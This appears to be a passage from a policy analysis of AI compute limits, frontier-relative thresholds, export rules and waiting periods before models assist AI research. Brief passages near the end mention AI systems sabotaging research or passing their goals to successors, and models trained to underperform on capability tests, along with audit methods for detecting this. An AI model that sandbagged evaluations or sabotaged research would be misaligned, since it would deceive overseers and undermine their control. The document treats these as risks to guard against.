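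Training runs resemble the lobbying model in one important way, because a developer can't recover what it spent if a rival's AI model turns out better. The other assumptions fit less well. The largest run doesn't always win: GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. Customers also still buy the second-best AI model. At equal compute, a leader with better methods would win more than half the time. Most importantly, the lobbyists have only one thing to spend on, while AI companies can move money from capped training runs into experiments and data.

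The result is still useful as a warning that a high ceiling could increase total frontier training, because followers that would have given up decide to compete, but it should not be used to predict the size of the increase. A low ceiling such as 10²⁵ FLOP would almost certainly reduce spending on training runs, since $14 million is tiny compared with what a leading position is worth.

### Ceilings compared with growth caps

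Developers behind the leader do much better under a high ceiling than under a cap on growth over their own past runs. In the table, their training compute is assumed to grow 4x a year whenever the rule allows, and the yearly growth cap is 58%.

| Illustrative developer | Years before an own-baseline cap would allow 10²⁷ FLOP | Years to catch the leader on a shared growth path | Years to catch the leader under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP |
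|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.5 | – | – |
| Fast follower | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Open-weight developer | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Small entrant | 15.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

The leader is freer under the ceiling for the first 18 months, when it can double its largest run without waiting for a yearly allowance. After that, either kind of growth cap would let it train larger models than the ceiling does. It would probably prefer a growth cap, most of all one on its own baseline, unless the ceiling was low and let it keep its existing model. Its chips could again be decisive if regulators later raised the ceiling in one large step. If the ceiling rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP overnight, a leader with five times the follower's chips could finish a run at the new limit in a fifth of the time the follower would need. A growth cap spreads the same increase over five years.

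A fast follower does about as well under a high ceiling as under a shared growth path, because it catches up in about 1.7 years either way. A follower that has fewer chips and can grow its training compute only 2.5x a year gains more from the ceiling, which it would reach in 2.5 years, compared with 3.5 years for the rising path. Under the 10²⁵ FLOP ceiling, a follower can't catch the leader's existing model with compute and has to rely on better methods.

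The entrant benefits most from a fixed limit. Increasing its training compute 2.5x a year, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 7.5 years, compared with 13.5 years to reach the shared path, and the price of a run at the limit would keep falling. Under the low ceiling, it could train at the legal maximum even sooner, within two years, but established companies might still be selling models trained with fifty times as much compute.

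For publishers of open weights, the largest difference between an absolute ceiling and a growth cap comes after they reach the limit. A model trained at the limit falls behind as a growth cap rises, but under an absolute ceiling a publisher could give everyone a starting point that no later model would exceed in training compute. Start-ups and universities would no longer have to pay for their own pretraining, and closed developers would find it harder to charge for a base model.

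## Who gains and who loses when limits follow the observed frontier

If limits are based on the largest training run developers have carried out, rather than on a path fixed in advance, a developer near the front can change its rivals' limits as well as its own.

### How one run moves everyone's limit

Suppose no run may exceed 1.58 times last year's largest. If F(t) is the largest run anyone carries out in year t, every developer's limit for the next year is

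C_i(t + 1) ≤ 1.58 × F(t).

If at least one developer trains at the limit every year, the limits are the same as on a shared path that rises by 58% a year. If nobody does so in a given year, later limits fall below that path. In the illustrative industry, the leader's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP permits runs of up to 7.9 × 10²⁶ in the first year. If the leader only repeats its old run and no rival trains anything larger, the limit in the second year stays at 7.9 × 10²⁶ instead of rising to 12.5 × 10²⁶. The industry never recovers the missed increase, so every later limit is 37% lower than it would have been.

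The table gives the limits in units of 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes that the follower's runs grow 4x a year from 10²⁶ FLOP whenever the limit allows.

| What developers do | Limit in year 1 | Limit in year 2 | Limit in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trains at the limit every year | 7.9 | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| Leader repeats its old run in year 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| Leader trains nothing in year 1 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 10.0 |

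If the leader trains nothing, the limit falls, because its earlier run no longer counts. Regulators could prevent the fall by basing the limit on the largest run so far, but it would still stop rising whenever nobody set a new record.

A leader can hold the limit down only until a rival has enough chips to train at the limit. In the example, the follower reaches that point in the second year. Once several developers are at the limit, one of them could stop training without changing it. To keep the limit down, they would all have to hold back, and their agreement would also restrict companies that had never joined it.

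A leader with better methods or more customers has the most to gain from a stalled limit, because it spends less on training and no rival can use a much larger run to catch up. The follower loses, since it could have afforded 12.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the second year. The small entrant gains because the limit rises more slowly. If the limit stayed at 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an entrant whose runs grew 4x a year would reach it in 4.8 years, compared with 6.7 on the shared path.

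A leader that depends on having the most chips wants a higher limit next year, and it can get one by training at this year's maximum, even if the model turns out badly. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $1.1 billion. Every rival would be allowed to use the higher limit too, so a wasteful run would make sense mainly for a company that could use the increase sooner than the others.

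The rule also has to specify how often the limit rises. If it only forbade runs more than 58% above the current record, a developer that set a new record every three months could increase its training compute by a factor of 1.58⁴, or 6.2, in a year, which is faster than the 5x of recent years. Yearly updates prevent this, but if the year's only record run slips from December into January, every developer loses a year's growth. If each company's limit instead followed its own largest run, only the company that delayed would lose it.

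Whether to count foreign runs is a harder choice. Suppose the follower is outside the cap and keeps growing 4x a year after it passes the leader. If its runs count towards the observed frontier, the domestic limit each year is 1.58 times the foreign developer's previous run, while its new run is four times that size. Domestic developers can therefore train with about 40% as much compute as their foreign rival each year. If the limit followed a preset path instead, they would fall further behind by a factor of 2.5 each year. Counting foreign runs gives the leader some protection, but it also gives the foreign developer a reason to hide its largest runs.

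Companies planning data centres would bear the uncertainty. Even if the reference run never shrinks, the limit after five years could be anywhere from 7.9 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If a cluster turns out to be six times too large for its owner's permitted training runs, a company with many customers can use the spare capacity to serve them, but a start-up that borrowed money to build the cluster might go bankrupt.

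### Fixed and relative thresholds

Regulators can also use the observed frontier to decide who has legal duties, such as testing and reporting, without limiting anyone's compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds and how many would be within one order of magnitude of the largest training run.

Their method starts with all the compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1x a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4x and 6.3x, with weights they call subjective. They assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within one order of magnitude of the largest accounted for 90% of training compute. The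 largest run's share varies between simulations because it has no single historical value.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

When they wrote, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its median forecast for the number of models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute is only 11 in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

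A fixed threshold therefore applies only to leaders at first, but gradually comes to cover almost everyone. The illustrative entrant, growing 4x a year from 10²⁴ FLOP, would pass 10²⁵ in 1.7 years. Under a relative threshold of a tenth of the largest run, it would stay exempt as long as the frontier grew faster than the entrant did. If the frontier grew 5x a year, the follower's existing model would also become exempt within about five months.

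A growth cap would take away much of this relief. With the frontier growing 58% a year, the follower's model would remain above the relative threshold for 18 months, and the entrant would reach the threshold in 4.2 years. The forecast of a stable 14 to 16 models a year assumes that the largest runs keep pulling away from the rest. If a cap let followers and entrants catch up to the frontier, the relative threshold would cover many more developers.

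Relative thresholds also let the leading developer free its rivals from regulation. If the leader trained a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, above every other developer's largest run. Developers that publish open weights would gain most from the exemption, but the leader's larger model would not make theirs any less dangerous.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

An American export rule from January 2025 shows how a government might use thresholds to preserve a lead. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on AI model weights. Kumar and Manning explain that models above 10²⁶ FLOP became "controlled models" and that the framework aimed to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on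 Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* mentions new security requirements for storing advanced chips. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the framework as a basis for rationing access to models and computing power.

The threshold was meant to cover models near the frontier, but it was fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would have covered dozens of models by 2028, including many that were no longer near the frontier. The bureau could have changed the threshold, but companies could have lobbied over each change.

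Export controls can instead set a time lag, such as keeping the largest clusters in restricted countries twelve months behind the largest anywhere. If the largest clusters grew 5x a year, those in restricted countries could have a fifth of the leading capacity. If growth slowed to 58% a year, they could have 63%, so developers in restricted countries would gain from a slowdown elsewhere without any change in the rule. A schedule of chip allowances with dates set in advance avoids this link, but regulators have to predict the frontier correctly. Suppose clusters in restricted countries start at a fifth of the largest and their allowances rise 5x a year. If the frontier then grew only 58% a year, they would catch up in 17 months.

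Governments could also restrict exports of only those closed models that are better than the best open-weight model. Developers of closed models that trail the leader could then export models no better than those anyone can already download. Publishers of open weights, including Chinese ones, would gain some control over what American export law covers, because each strong open release would end restrictions on closed models that are no better. The leader's newest models would be restricted until open ones caught up, which currently takes about four to six months.

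The framework offers no evidence about how companies respond to such rules, because it was withdrawn before they had to comply. Compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was rescinding the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formalise the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later.

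### Waiting periods for AI research

Waiting periods let developers train large models but restrict how soon those models may help with AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers use only models trained at least nine months earlier for this work. Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and on 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen its wait over time. Developers may use each new model for AI research once its wait ends, so the restriction follows the frontier with a fixed delay.

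Waiting costs a company most when its newest model makes its research much faster. Suppose the old model multiplies research speed by s₁ and the new one by s₂. If the company has to wait W days before using the new model, it loses

W × (1 − s₁/s₂)

days of progress at the new speed. In the table, the leader's new model raises its research speed from 1.5 to 2 times what people could achieve alone, while the follower's raises it from 1.05 to 1.1.

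| Wait | Leader's loss per model | Follower's loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | 0.6 days |
| 60 days | 15 days | 2.7 days |
| 90 days | 22.5 days | 4.1 days |
| 9 months | 68 days | 12 days |

These multipliers are illustrative, although METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to a doubling. Constantin reports that Anthropic had recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains. Both companies would therefore have something to lose. The nine-month figure is probably too low for a leader. A leading company may have trained several models in that time and would have to use one from two or three generations back.

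Short waits may not slow the industry much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research carries on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly older than the one on hold. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he had hoped for in September. The result depends on a single forecasting model of a process nobody has observed, but the explanation is convincing for any wait that is short compared with the time between AI models.

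The nine-month rule is much stricter, and its effect grows when progress speeds up. If the best models gain 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a nine-month-old model is 12 points behind. If they gain 32 points a year, it is 24 points behind. The AI Futures Project likes this feature because it most wants a slowdown when progress is rapid, and because sceptics who expect slow progress should expect the rule to restrict little. Compared with the project's minimum shares for customers and safety research, the rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later. It would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals.

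A developer behind the frontier can avoid the wait if the rule covers only record-breaking models, as Anthropic's trial does. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says that Anthropic's 14-day wait begins after it trains a model that "advances the frontier".

If developers had to wait before using a new model for their own AI research, they might also release it to the public sooner. The AI Futures Project expects companies to release models before using them this way, and welcomes this because society would have more time to respond. A follower not covered by the rule could then distil the model, or use it for research, while its developer was still waiting.

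This makes the release date important for competition with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be about 13 to 14 months behind without the benefits of following American developers, compared with six or seven months today. It cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a 13-month lead, but that distillation removes about half of it. ChinaTalk judges that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, under limits on compute or on AI-assisted research. Holding back releases would reduce the lead less, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. A waiting period combined with prompt release would therefore help followers more than holding back releases.

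Open-weight models make long waits harder to sustain. If open models trail closed ones by four to six months, someone not bound by the rule could download a new open model better than anything a leading company could legally use under a nine-month wait. Under a 60- or 90-day wait, the leader's permitted model would usually still be better. A new entrant would lose little under either wait, because it has no frontier model of its own to wait for.

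Regulators would also have to decide when the waiting period starts. If it starts when a company declares a model finished, a company that first spends two extra months on safety training would start its wait two months later. That conflicts with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), which says that policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories. Starting the wait when a model first passes a capability test would remove most of the disadvantage, but regulators would then have to test models during training.

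Exemptions favor companies that can describe their work in the right terms. Anthropic's trial exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what qualifies. The AI Futures Project would like similar exemptions but would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse. It also suggests combining the wait with a minimum share of compute for published safety research and banning safety research on the remaining compute, so that auditors would not have to judge each project's purpose.

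### Allowances that fall with rank

Formula One, the motor-racing championship, gives its leaders a smaller allowance, which goes further than delaying them. It limits both wind-tunnel tests and the computing that teams use to simulate airflow. Under the scale it introduced for 2022, the previous year's champions received 70% of a standard testing allowance. Each lower place added five percentage points, up to 115% for the tenth-placed team, which could therefore test 64% more than the champions.

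The same scale, applied to a standard limit of 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would allow the leading AI developer 5.5 × 10²⁶ and the tenth-ranked one 9.1 × 10²⁶. Only a lower-ranked developer with plenty of money could use the extra compute, so the scale would do little for a start-up that couldn't afford even the leader's reduced allowance.

Prize money and prestige give racing teams strong reasons not to lose on purpose, but an AI developer might be happy to rank second officially while using a better model in private. Formula One officials can rely on public race results, whereas an AI regulator has to find out which models exist.

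### Measuring the frontier

Developers often do not publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI had training-compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023. Information also arrives late. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data behind their forecast, partly because that year's data was likely to be incomplete several months into 2025. A regulator that had to announce a limit every January would need private records from the companies.

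A mistake in estimating the compute of the largest run would affect every developer. If the estimate is twice the true figure, every developer's limit doubles, which equals 18 months of growth at 58% a year. Under an own-baseline cap, the same mistake would help only one company.

Unreleased models are a more serious problem. Epoch AI's database omits models that nobody reveals, although Epoch thinks the largest ones usually become public. ChinaTalk says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. If the observed limit counts only released models, the leader could train a model at 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and keep it internal. The public record would remain 5 × 10²⁶, so rivals' limit would not rise the following year, while the leader could already use its larger model for research. Counting internal models would prevent this, but inspectors would then need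 access to the leader's most valuable secrets.

Auditors would still need access to companies' models and research records if limits measured capability instead of compute, as Pachocki's perplexity limits would. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that developers cannot prepare for. It worries that companies might train models to underperform. Auditors could check for this by training the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden abilities appear, or by having other AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

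Somebody then has to certify the result. The group's possible auditors include government agencies, independent organisations and representatives of other AI companies. Rivals would understand the evidence best, but they would also want the information for themselves, and each would gain from a particular estimate. A follower at the limit would prefer a high estimate of the frontier, as would a developer trying to escape a relative threshold. A leader that wanted the limit to stop rising would prefer a low one.

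Independent evaluators still lack some of the access they would need. Zvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. Fist and colleagues want the government to have more visibility into automated AI research, which would also help a regulator enforce waiting periods.

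Even with an accurate, trusted measurement, announcing next year's limit would reveal the size of the largest run, including one that its developer kept secret, because anyone could divide the limit by 1.58. Regulators could hide the exact figure by rounding the limit down to 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten. But a small increase in the leader's run could then raise everyone's limit by a factor of 2 or 2.5, up to two years' permitted growth at once.
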